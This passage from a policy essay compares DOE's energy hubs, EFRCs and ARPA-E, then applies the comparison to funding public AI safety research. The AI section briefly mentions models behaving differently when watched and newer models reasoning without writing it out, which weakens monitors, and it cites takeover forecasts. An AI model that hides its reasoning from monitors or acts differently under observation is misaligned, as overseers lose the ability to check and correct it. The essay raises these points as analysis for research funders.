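The cancellations did include some "hydrogen hubs", but these are regional groups of planned hydrogen plants, pipelines and customers, unrelated to the Energy Innovation Hubs despite the similar name. DOE now wants to spend $1.2 billion of the hydrogen hub money on supercomputers and quantum computing, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026).

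ARPA-E's place on the list is more surprising, because it commits a project's full cost at the start. That protects the project from Congress but evidently not from DOE itself. Congress has also done little to help. In May 2026, House appropriators rejected an attempt to reverse about $9 billion of DOE's terminations, at the same meeting where they approved more money for the Office of Science.

### What protected the centres

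Being labelled basic science helps a centre survive, but administrations decide for themselves what counts as basic. The most popular explanation for survival is that basic science has support in both parties, while many Republicans see applied energy research as a subsidy for particular industries. The 2025 cancellations fit this explanation well, but other cases do not. The 2018 request proposed ending two hubs in the basic-research office, and Congress saved the critical materials hub several times although it belonged to an applied office. The 2027 request would also make its deepest cuts to some of the most basic research in BES.

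National laboratories give a centre a permanent employer and a senator who cares about it, as Alexander's support for Oak Ridge showed. They did not protect the EERCs' funding in BES, however, even though laboratories led all 11 of those centres. A centre also does not need a laboratory in charge to win support. The University of North Carolina leads CHASE and Stanford leads one of the new battery hubs, and the 2027 request would fully fund both budget lines.

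A wide spread of partners probably matters more in Congress than in the White House. In 2017 the critical materials hub supported 330 people at four national laboratories and six universities, so closing it would have affected several states. EPSCoR is the clearest case, because it exists to send research money to states that get little of it. The administration proposed to end it in 2018, but Congress increased its funding, and the 2027 request leaves its funding at $25 million.

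Cost only partly explains which centres survived. The battery and solar fuels hubs take up less than 2% of BES's budget, so ending them would save little and annoy their supporters. But the EERCs' low cost to BES, only $7 million a year, did not protect them.

The EERCs were also only two years old, so they had fewer supporters in Congress. The EFRC program had been through 16 budgets by 2025, and many members had a university at home that had won an award or hoped to. Still, Congress protected the desalination hub before it had hired anyone, so a new centre can survive if appropriators want it. According to Lewis-Burke's *Appropriations Update House Appropriations Committee Favorably Reports FY 2020 Energy and Water* (2019), House appropriators still named it as one of four hubs to fund in full.

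The clearest difference between the EERCs and the older centres was that the EERCs were more closely tied to one administration's goals. DOE could describe batteries as a way to cut emissions under Biden and as support for the power grid under Trump, without changing much in the laboratory. It could also choose new subjects for the EFRC program at each competition. The EERCs had a Biden administration slogan in their name, and several of them served targets for hydrogen, offshore wind or carbon removal. The White House promises in its 2027 budget, quoted by Zhang, to end "climate change and Green New Scam research".

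The Earthshots program has ended, but in its 2027 request BES still lists two of the program's subjects, enhanced geothermal energy and energy storage, among the technologies it wants to support. A team that studied geothermal energy for an Earthshot centre could therefore apply to BES again, though it would be wise not to present the work as an Earthshot and might have no reason to mention the program's cost target of $45 per megawatt-hour.

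## Hubs and ARPA-E portfolios compared

DOE gives a hub's money to one team under one director, usually for at least five years. ARPA-E would divide the same money among dozens of teams, let them try competing ideas for about three years and expect most of them to fail. No study appears to have compared the results of the two approaches. Many small projects are probably the better choice when one success would be enough, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one success, but a hub has the advantage when success depends on several parts that must work together.

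### How ARPA-E chooses and runs its projects

ARPA-E depends on its program directors, who are scientists and engineers who join the agency for three or four years. Each one looks for a problem that other funders have neglected and pitches a program to colleagues, who try to find fault with it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that several former program directors said the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. A typical program has about $30 million for 10 to 15 projects.

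By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had received 10,227 short concept papers, and about 5% led to an offer to negotiate an award. Outside reviewers scored the full applications, but program directors did not have to follow the scores. The committee's consultants found that 49% of the projects ARPA-E chose would not have been funded if it had funded the highest-scoring applications until the money ran out.

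When two applications had the same average score, program directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. This makes sense for an agency that funds risky research, because experts rarely argue over a safe proposal. The consultants found no sign that projects with low scores did worse, although too few projects had finished to be sure.

Before the work starts, an ARPA-E program director negotiates technical milestones with each team. They meet at least once a quarter, and the program director rates the project green, yellow or red. ARPA-E does not renew projects, though it sometimes adds money to them. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, it has also held SCALEUP competitions since 2019, in which teams it funded earlier can win money to build their technology at a larger scale.

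Totals published by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) work out to an average of about $2.5 million per project since 2009.

### What $25 million a year buys

The table uses the average ARPA-E award that the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reported in 2014, about $3 million over three years. It also uses the original funding rate for a hub and the 2026 rates for battery hubs and EFRCs.

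| Form | Yearly cost of each | How many $25 million a year supports | Who decides what to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, original size | $25 million | 1 | One director |
| Battery hub, current size | About $13 million | 2 | Two directors |
| EFRC | $3 million to $4.5 million | 5 to 8 | Five to eight directors |
| ARPA-E project | About $1 million | About 25 at once | About 25 team leaders, under two or three program directors |

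The $125 million for one original hub over five years would pay for 41 ARPA-E projects. This comparison slightly favours ARPA-E, because a hub pays its managers out of its award, while ARPA-E has a separate budget for staff and other running costs. In 2026 that budget was $40 million of the agency's $350 million total. If DOE took the same share from the $125 million, it could afford about 37 projects. The administration's 2027 request would keep running costs at $40 million but cut the total to $200 million, raising their share to a fifth.

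For the same money, EFRCs would involve more senior scientists than a hub. The Department of Energy's *A Comparison of Research Center Funding Modalities* (2015) gives 30 to 65 senior investigators for a hub and 12 to 25 for an EFRC. Five to eight EFRCs would therefore have 60 to 200, though many would work for their centre only part-time.

### One success or five matching parts

The percentages in the following examples are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

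Suppose DOE spends $125 million on 41 projects at about $3 million each. Each project has a 3% chance of producing an important technology, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that a single project fails is 97%, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.97⁴¹ ≈ 71%

Almost every project in this set will fail, but the set will probably produce something. An agency would therefore be wrong to judge each program director by the share of projects that succeeded.

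Now suppose the technology needs five parts, such as two electrodes, an electrolyte, a membrane and a coating. Five teams each look for one part, working separately, and each has a 60% chance of finding it. The technology works only if all five succeed:

chance that all five succeed = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

Each team will probably do its job, and the technology will probably still fail.

The 71% in the first example depends heavily on the projects being independent. All 41 projects could instead be new kinds of battery, none of which would be worth making if lithium-ion batteries became cheap. If there is an even chance of that, and each project otherwise has a 6% chance of success, the average chance per project is still 3%. But the chance of at least one success falls to 46%, because half the time every project fails together. ARPA-E is exposed to this problem within each program, since one person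 chose the subject and recommended the projects. Unlike a hub with one target, ARPA-E reduces the risk by running many programs and by holding an open competition every three years for ideas that fit none of them.

Coordination can raise the 8% chance that all five parts succeed. A hub director who sees that the membrane team is stuck can send it more people, or ask the electrolyte team for a liquid that does less damage to membranes. If this raised each part's chance of success from 60% to 80%, the chance that all five succeed would rise to 33%. At 90%, it would be 59%.

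However, DOE could use the money to pay for several attempts at each part. With three independent attempts at 60% each, the chance of finding a given part is about 94%, and of finding all five, 72%. This would be better than the well-run hub, provided that any successful electrode works with any successful electrolyte. That is often untrue in batteries and solar fuels, where three catalysts that did well in separate tests might all be wrong for the device. The case for a hub therefore depends less on how many parts a technology has than on how closely they have to match. If engineers can agree in advance on how the parts will connect, separate teams can do much of the work.

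ARPA-E can also do some coordinating. Its program directors suggest partners to teams and change one project's goals in light of another's results. But the National Academies' committee thought the agency was too small to fund every technology that a new energy system needs. At the time, ARPA-E had about $280 million a year and 15 program directors. DARPA, the military agency it was modeled on, had about $3 billion a year and nearly 100 program managers, and its offices could support a whole group of related technologies for decades.

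### Choosing problems and stopping failures

DOE usually chooses a hub's subject before it invites applications, and a bad choice commits it for five years. A bad choice by an ARPA-E program director costs about $30 million and ends in about three years. EFRC applicants have more freedom to choose their subject than hub applicants do.

The quality of ARPA-E's choices depends on the people it hires. Program directors told the committee that their short terms motivated them to work hard at finding and supporting promising ideas so that they could make an impact. They said that people in long-term posts, by contrast, often build up constituencies. But according to Lowry's *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (2026), the National Academies' second evaluation found that more program directors now come from national laboratories or are late in their careers. Most have never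 worked at a start-up. Such people may know the science very well but may be less inclined to back an idea that their former colleagues consider foolish.

ARPA-E ends failing projects less often than its reputation suggests, although supporters often praise it for doing so. It had cancelled about 15 of 362 projects by early 2014, and the 2017 committee counted 25 early endings among 440 projects, or about 6%. Program directors more often changed the goals. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, usually because the team had learned something. This is a reasonable way to run uncertain research, but a project that met all its milestones did not necessarily achieve its original goals.

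ARPA-E's main advantage in stopping projects is that their funding usually runs out after about three years without the agency having to act. The team then has to persuade someone else to fund the work. A hub's managers can drop a line of research, as the battery hub did with lithium-oxygen, but DOE has found it much harder to stop funding a hub. An EFRC is in between, since it can apply for more funding but has to beat other teams to get it.

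Ending projects quickly also has a drawback. The committee cited the economist Gustavo Manso, who argued in 2011 that people searching for a completely new approach need both tolerance of early failure and a long time to work. ARPA-E tolerates failure but checks on its teams every quarter and stops funding them after three years. A hub offers more time, although the battery hub's experience shows that even five years can be too short.

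### Keeping a team and finding it customers

Many projects outlast the program director who chose them, because a new director spends the first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects and designing a new program. In the committee's data, 70% of projects changed program director at least once. The consultants found no link between a change of director and a project's final rating or its chance of early termination. After adjusting for the type of organization and the size and length of the award, they also found that projects that changed director were more likely to file a patent application.

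This is reassuring about government staff but is weak evidence about the researchers. A hub can keep the same chemists and engineers together for ten years, and they can build resources that others will use, such as the battery hub's database of electrolytes. An ARPA-E team has to look for new money almost as soon as its work goes well. That may be good for a start-up, which needs investors anyway, but it is harder on a university group, whose doctoral students often need more than three years to finish.

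Neither hubs nor ARPA-E portfolios last long enough to bring most energy technologies to market. The American Energy Innovation Council, a group of business leaders, estimated that this often takes 10 to 15 years, and that going from a working demonstration to commercial production takes hundreds of millions of dollars (AEIC 2016). A hub can prepare for this by including future customers as members from the start, which the reactor hub did well. But companies can belong to a hub for years without promising to buy anything.

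ARPA-E gives every project an adviser on how to reach the market. Young companies told the 2017 committee that this help was useful, while companies that had already sold products got little from it. Another part of DOE sometimes takes over a project. In 2010, ARPA-E started a program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, using ideas that DOE's fossil energy office was not considering, such as enzymes and extreme cold. The office later funded three of the program's 15 projects.

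Private money is less dependable. Natron Energy used an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries and in 2024 announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. According to Grist, it could not find investors for the factory and closed in 2025. SCALEUP is meant to help at this stage but has only about $40 million a year. The 2026 evaluation recommended raising that to $120 million, on top of ARPA-E's existing budget.

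### What supporters of each form argue

Steven Chu argued for hubs from his experience of Bell Labs, which mixed scientists and engineers and made decisions quickly. The 2014 task force argued more narrowly that hubs and bioenergy centres were excellent for removing obstacles "at the system level", where the needs of engineers and customers have to influence the basic science. It thought hubs did not suit problems that were too small, basic science with a very long horizon, or the deployment of finished technology.

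The task force cited 2012 and 2013 reviews of the EFRCs, which concluded that the centres had made progress that separate grants to the same scientists probably would not have produced. This is the right claim to make for the centres, but the reviewers relied on their own judgment and had no comparison group.

Scholars who favour ARPA-E tend to emphasize its program directors. In a 2011 assessment of the agency, William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta saw the program director's job as finding neglected opportunities and the researchers who could pursue them. They also reported that ARPA-E had formed an alliance with DOE's much larger energy efficiency office, which could develop the results further. The 2017 committee also cited the economist Richard Nelson, who wrote in 1962 that researchers need freedom to change direction as results come in. Nelson was writing about the transistor at Bell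 Labs, so his argument supports Chu's account of good research management as much as it supports ARPA-E.

Fusion is probably ARPA-E's best example of the benefits of spreading money across different designs. When the agency entered the field in 2014, two large-scale approaches dominated it, and ARPA-E funded cheaper, less conventional ones. ARPA-E (2026) says it has since spent about $134 million on fusion, slightly more than one original hub would have cost over five years. It reports that this work later attracted $1.5 billion in private funding and that the number of fusion companies rose from 12 to more than 50. A single fusion hub would have had to choose among these designs at the start, when nobody knew which was best. But ARPA-E was not responsible for all of the industry's growth, which also benefited from better magnets and investors' growing interest in clean power, and raising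 money is much easier than selling electricity from fusion.

Many supporters want both forms. *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*, in Physics Today, reported that C. Dan Mote, then president of the National Academy of Engineering, gave Chu part of the credit for ARPA-E's success. Laura Diaz Anadon and her Harvard colleagues welcomed hubs, EFRCs and ARPA-E in 2009. AEIC's *The Power of Innovation* (2017) called for $1 billion a year for ARPA-E and for more hubs and EFRCs. Supporting both is easier for people who don't have to set the budget. The task force made a cheaper suggestion, that hubs invite the leaders of EFRCs and ARPA-E projects in their field to their regular meetings.

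### What the evaluations can and cannot show

The 2017 committee studied ARPA-E's first six years and concluded that the agency was "not failing and is not in need of reform". About half of its projects had published results in scientific journals, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had received further funding. The committee warned that pressure for quick successes would do more harm than good. Because the committee had only about three years of finished projects to examine, it could judge how well the agency was run but not whether ARPA-E had changed how Americans produce or use energy. The National Academies also stated that comparing ARPA-E with other uses of federal money was outside the study's scope and impossible with the data available.

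The 2026 evaluation compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and lost, which for some questions is much more informative than a total. The winners went on to get more patents and more funding. Grist adds that about 40% of grants led other companies to enter the same area. DOE has published no comparison with losing applicants for hubs or EFRCs. The method still has a weakness, because program directors presumably chose the companies they thought most likely to succeed, and some of those would have done well anyway. An award may also attract investors just by making a company look good.

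The 2026 committee's instructions, which the National Academies published, covered how ARPA-E fits into DOE's wider mission and what other programs could learn from it. They did not include a comparison with hubs either. The 2014 task force examined all four of DOE's new forms but did not compare their results. DOE's 2015 comparison covers the size, length and purpose of hubs, EFRCs and bioenergy centres, but leaves out ARPA-E.

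Batteries would be a good subject for a direct comparison. The battery hub opened in late 2012, and in 2013 ARPA-E's RANGE program funded Solid Power, which was developing solid-state batteries for electric cars, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU 2026). Researchers could track the people, patents and companies that came out of the hub and out of ARPA-E's battery projects from the same period, then compare what each produced per dollar. They would have to decide how to divide credit for Form Energy, which started with research from the hub but which Grist counts among ARPA-E's successes.

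## Organizing public research on AI safety

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, measure their dangers and limit the harm they can do. AI companies do much of this work, but governments also fund it. Those governments face the same choice DOE did between one managed team and many separate ones. Britain has so far done both, with a government institute of more than 100 technical staff and grants to about 60 outside projects.

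None of DOE's forms of funding fits AI safety perfectly. Researchers do not agree on a target for a hub, but small teams can't easily get the computing power or access to unreleased models that some of the work needs. The field may also change too quickly for awards designed for energy research.

### Who funds what at the end of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI models before release and studies questions such as how much they could help with cyberattacks and how to control a model that does not behave as intended. AISI's *About* lists a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet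 Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the pledge at $161 million. At the same exchange rate, AISI's yearly budget is about $89 million, or three and a half times that of an Energy Innovation Hub.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI follow human intentions and stay under human control. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and later grew to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, in which more than 800 teams applied, 101 wrote full proposals with help from AISI's staff, and 60 won grants. The average grant was about £450,000 ($600,000) in total, much less than an EFRC gets in one year.

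The AI Security Institute (AISI) said then that it would open a second round in the summer. In *The Alignment Project*, it later described a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The winners therefore cannot count on another round when their money runs out, whereas an EFRC director can at least expect a competition.

Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), works much like ARPA-E, with program directors who each develop a subject. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began by aiming to give mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe to use. Nine teams worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

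ARIA also tried something closer to a hub. In June 2025 it offered £18 million for a single founding team to lead the program's machine learning research (DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). By the end of that year it had shifted the program's focus from this research to its mathematical tools, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Under a new program director, Nora Ammann, the program then moved towards practical uses, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA now offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build secure products. AI tools and a team of friendly hackers will test these products (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*).

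The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has typically given each of its AI institutes about $20 million over five years, so they are close to EFRCs in size and duration. Most study uses of AI, such as in farming or education, but one led by the University of Maryland works on making AI trustworthy. In December 2025, NSF also announced Tech Labs, a plan to give full-time research teams $10 million to $50 million a year. That is enough to fund a hub, but the plan covers technology in general.

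Some European politicians and scientists want a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a plan to put €20 billion into very large computing centres to CERN. The name could mean an organization with one management and one site, like a hub, or a shared machine where rival teams of visiting scientists run their own experiments, since CERN is both.

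| Program | Money | Length | Who decides what to try | Closest DOE form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's own research | £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million | No fixed end | Its managers | Hub, though as permanent as a national laboratory |
| Alignment Project | £27 million for about 60 grants | One round so far | The applicants | A portfolio of projects smaller than EFRCs |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies by call | A program director | ARPA-E |
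| NSF's AI institutes | About $4 million a year each | Five years | The winning team, within a theme | EFRC |
| NSF's Tech Labs | $10 million to $50 million a year each, as planned | Several years | The winning team | Hub |
| "CERN for AI" | Billions of euros | Permanent | Depends on the version | A very large hub or a shared facility |

The last column is an outside comparison with DOE's programs, and the funders do not classify themselves this way. ARIA is the clearest match. AISI is the hardest to place because DOE's hubs only did research, while AISI also tests companies' products and advises ministers.

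### The case for a hub

The best argument for a hub is that companies are more likely to give it access to unreleased AI models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a thief could do a lot of damage with it. A company can check the security of one institute and sign one agreement with it, but is much less likely to do so for 60 university groups.

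How much this matters depends on the research. Anyone can download and study open-weight AI models, and the AI Security Institute found that two recent ones were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A university group can therefore do a lot without a company's permission, but it would be studying new dangers months after they first appeared. The institute's comparison also covered only cyber skills.

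A hub can also offer steady jobs, which help a public team recruit and keep experienced researchers. AISI's technology chief used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its other senior researchers include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies pay such people far more than a government does, and few would give up that salary for a grant that might end in a year. A public team that keeps losing its engineers also has to keep relearning how to run the same experiments.

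Some safety work also needs several kinds of specialist at once. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, takes one group to build a realistic network, another to get the best performance out of the model, and a third to design safeguards and test whether they stop it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another example, from Anthropic. When a model does something it should not, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking" at the time, which is a question for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The investigators and the interpretability researchers need to work with the same model and records, and probably to attend the same meetings.

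Combining work on AI safety is similar to the solar fuels hub's problem of matching catalysts to semiconductors, though the parts usually fit together more easily. A team in one city can build a safeguard and a team in another can attack it, provided both have the model. The case for putting teams under one management is therefore strongest for testing new models and investigating incidents, where the work is urgent and much of the information is secret.

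### The case for many teams

The battery hub could weigh a cell and measure its energy, but AI safety has no comparable unit. A model that passes every test may still be unsafe, because the tests may have missed something or the model may behave differently when it is being watched. A hub told to "make AI safe" would probably have goals as vague as those of the buildings hub, and reviewers would have as much trouble telling whether it had met them.

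Narrower problems can have concrete targets. A funder could ask for a monitor that catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts to steal data while raising a false alarm in fewer than one case in a thousand. ARIA's cybersecurity call also has a clear pass-or-fail test, which is whether a product withstands the hackers' attacks. A hub could work well for such a problem, but it would cover only a small part of the field.

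Researchers also disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. Three of the Alignment Project's grants show how far apart they are:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little tendency to pursue goals as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
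- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris treat the problem as one of rules and incentives. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to change the method that adjusts a model during training, because with today's methods nobody can predict which of many possible solutions the model will settle on.

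A hub director would have to favour one of these ideas, which could waste the whole award, or give each a department, which would produce something like a portfolio with an extra layer of management. Separate grants are a cheap way to find out whether one of the three is right.

Separate grants can still fail together if they rest on the same assumption. Many safety methods depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If this continues, every project that relies on written reasoning will lose value at about the same time. A funder needs to spread its money across different assumptions as well as different teams.

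The last argument for a portfolio is that small grants make it easy to drop a line of research. In interpretability, for example, leading researchers tried for years to take models apart and explain completely how they work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains that the team at Google DeepMind turned from this to more practical problems in 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. A public centre that had won five years of funding in 2024 to explain a model completely would now be halfway through a plan that two of the leading teams had largely abandoned.

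But both company teams kept their staff and tools when they changed direction, as a good hub director is supposed to do. ARIA's program also continued through its changes of direction. These cases are good evidence against fixing a research plan for five years, but they don't support hiring people for only one year.

### A five-year award against the forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, make the most pressing case against a slow start. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In November 2026 they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts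 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues drew their main evidence from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

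DOE's timetable looks very slow beside this forecast. Ten months after opening its latest EFRC competition, the department does not appear to have named the winners. A government that opened a competition for an AI safety hub in January 2027 and took ten months to pick a winner would finish in November 2027. If the hub then took as long as the battery hub to choose its main directions, it would settle on them in late 2029. By then, on this forecast, AI would have been doing better research than the hub's staff for about two years.

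Small grants can start much sooner. AISI's Challenge Fund supports projects of up to £200,000, and teams are due a decision eight to ten weeks after they first apply, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. ARIA considers cybersecurity proposals every quarter. It may fund nobody in a given quarter, pause the call or close it early, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. This flexibility helps the agency react quickly but makes planning harder for applicants.

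The forecast could easily be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate concerns one company. The forecasters' views have also moved a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

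Other readers of the METR report reached a wide range of conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also includes a section on the many sceptics.

A government can prepare for the shortest forecasts being right or wrong by employing people for five years but planning their research for much shorter periods. If those forecasts are right, money that arrives in 2029 will be nearly useless, and only public teams that already exist or can start within months will matter. If they are wrong, a government that made only one-year grants will reach 2030 without an experienced team of its own. A public team could copy Anthropic's interpretability team, which now aims mostly at work that will help immediately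 or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science.

It would also make sense to spend more in the first two years than in the last two. DOE's 2014 task force advised a gradual rise instead, and it was right about new hubs. But an existing institute can put money to use faster, so the argument for spending early applies mostly to expanding teams that already work well.

### What $25 million a year can buy

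The leading AI companies each spend billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing. At $10 billion a year, a company spends the equivalent of a hub's yearly budget in about 22 hours. A hub of the original size could not train a model to compete with those companies' models.

Under the British biosecurity plan, the government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At list price, the credits are worth up to about $268 million, or nearly eleven years of a hub's $25 million annual budget. They presumably cost the companies less than that, but they show how small a hub's budget is to the firms it would study.

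Computing is the tightest limit. If graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, rent for $2.50 an hour each, a hub's entire annual budget of $25 million would rent about 1,100 of them for a year, with nothing left for staff. Solstice, a supercomputer that Nvidia and Oracle are helping DOE build at Argonne, will have 100,000 GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. It is one of nine new supercomputers planned for three national laboratories. If DOE reserved 1% of Solstice for safety research, that would provide nearly as much computing as the hub could rent.

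Money matters less for some kinds of research. Economists who study incentives mostly need time, and researchers can learn a lot about how models deceive people from small models or from modest use of large ones. But only a company or a very large public program could afford to try out a new training method at full scale.

A small public program is probably most useful for work that companies have little reason to do or that nobody would trust them to do, such as testing their own products. AISI could test companies' models on $89 million a year because the companies had already paid to build them.

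### Three designs for the same money

The table shows three ways a government could spend $25 million a year for five years. It uses assumed costs of $250,000 a year per person, including all expenses, and $2.50 an hour to rent a GPU. The figure for staff is low for the best AI engineers.

| Design | Yearly budget | People | GPUs running all year | Separate research plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | $15 million for staff, $10 million for computing | 60 | About 460 | 1 |
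| Six centres the size of an EFRC | $3 million for staff and $1 million for computing at each, and $1 million for joint meetings | 72 | About 46 at each | 6 |
| A shared facility with 40 small projects | $12 million for projects, $5 million for facility staff, $8 million for computing | 48 researchers and 20 facility staff | About 370, shared | 40 |

A single hub would be the best of the three options at getting access to unreleased models, and it could run an experiment that needs all 60 of its people. Its first problem would probably be that its subject went out of date while it was still hiring. The battery hub had a similar problem when it misjudged how fast lithium-ion batteries would improve. An AI safety hub might spend a year building tools to read models' written reasoning, then find that new models no longer wrote down the important parts.

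The government could reduce this risk by reviewing the subject every six months and letting the director change it without a new competition. That would require a lot of trust in the director, because a hub that can change its goal freely is very hard to hold to account. The solar fuels hub called its hydrogen work complete although no device was yet efficient, durable and cheap, and a safety hub could likewise call its work on a method complete when the method had never really worked.

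With six centres, six directors could back six different theories, and if one turned out to be wrong, the other five centres would carry on. They would first run short of access to the AI companies, because each centre would have to negotiate on its own and a company might agree to work with only two. With 46 GPUs each, the centres would mostly study small or open-weight models and publish the results.

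As with the EFRCs, nobody would be responsible for making sure that anyone used the results. Six AI safety centres would also lack the shared facilities that DOE funds separately from the EFRCs. The battery team that developed the AMPIX test cell, for example, could look inside working batteries because DOE had paid for the accelerators that made the X-rays. BES spends about $1.4 billion a year on such facilities, more than ten times what it spends on EFRCs.

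**A shared facility.** The third design supplies that missing half. The facility's 20 staff would run the computers, keep the models secure and negotiate with companies for everyone. Outside teams would apply for short projects at about $300,000 a year, a little more than the cost of one researcher, and would use the computers for free. This design would allow more ideas to be tried than the other two, and a failed project would end without anyone having to cancel it.

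The first time the facility allocated computing time, its managers would have to choose among 40 unrelated requests without being responsible for any result. DOE's original plan for bioenergy had the same weakness, because it included four shared facilities but made nobody responsible for the fuel. One AI safety team might find a flaw in a monitor that another team knew how to fix, but nobody would be responsible for putting the two teams in touch.

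A tight budget could also leave the government with well-run computers and few people to use them. A facility has staff and contracts that are hard to cut, so agencies tend to cut small grants first. DOE's 2027 request, for example, would protect its shared facilities while cutting the core research programs that pay many of their users.

The shared facility's faults look easier to fix than those of the other two. It could hire two or three program directors and give each a question to answer and the power to connect projects, as ARPA-E does. It could also use part of Solstice or a similar public machine and spend the $8 million saved on researchers. A hub with the wrong subject or centres with no access to models are harder to fix halfway through an award.

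### When the company is the subject of the research

All three designs would depend on the goodwill of AI companies, and the energy centres are a poor guide on this point. Westinghouse and the Tennessee Valley Authority helped to run the reactor hub, and they wanted its software to be accurate because they would lose money if it was wrong. But an AI safety centre might test the next product of a company that helps it, and a bad result could delay the release or give regulators a reason to act.

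Companies have some reason to want the truth about their models, since a model that attacks its users' computers would hurt their business, but they may prefer to learn it privately. They also have more influence over public research than the size of their donations suggests.

OpenAI has given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it. Amazon's contribution to the launch included £5 million in cloud credits for computing, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* listed Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, among the project's initial advisers, before OpenAI became a funder. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

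None of this shows that a company has changed a finding. Kolter is a respected researcher, and it would be hard to form a good advisory board from people with no ties to the industry. The more likely danger is that researchers avoid certain questions without anyone asking them to. A team that hopes for more credits next year, or for jobs at the company, may choose to study a flaw that the company is happy to discuss.

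Cash in a common fund is safer than credits or access, because a company cannot easily take the money back once it has paid. Credits tie a project to the donor's models, and the donor can decide not to renew the credits. The British biosecurity laboratory seems vulnerable to this pressure, since its promised credits could be worth twice the government's contribution, but its conflict of interest is smaller than AISI's would be because it will mostly study biological threats rather than the companies.

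Anthropic has proposed to give outsiders more access than most public researchers get now. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and let them see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see. They would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Using several organizations is a good idea, because one may notice or publish what another leaves out. But the plan is voluntary, and a company that invites evaluators can usually end their access.

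A government that pays for a centre could settle some of this in the contract before the work starts. The company could have a fixed period, say 30 days, to ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but it could not stop publication or end access because of a critical result. Company representatives could advise on which problems matter, but would not vote on grants or renewal. JCESR is a useful precedent for settling terms early, though it also let its industrial partners help govern the hub.

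The government should also ask reviewers about shares, recent jobs and consulting work. DOE's auditors found conflict-of-interest certificates missing for several people who helped choose the hubs, and AI safety has fewer experts without a financial interest. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave too few reviewers. Publishing reviewers' connections would at least let readers judge for themselves. Other teams could also repeat many of the experiments on open-weight models without needing anything from a company.
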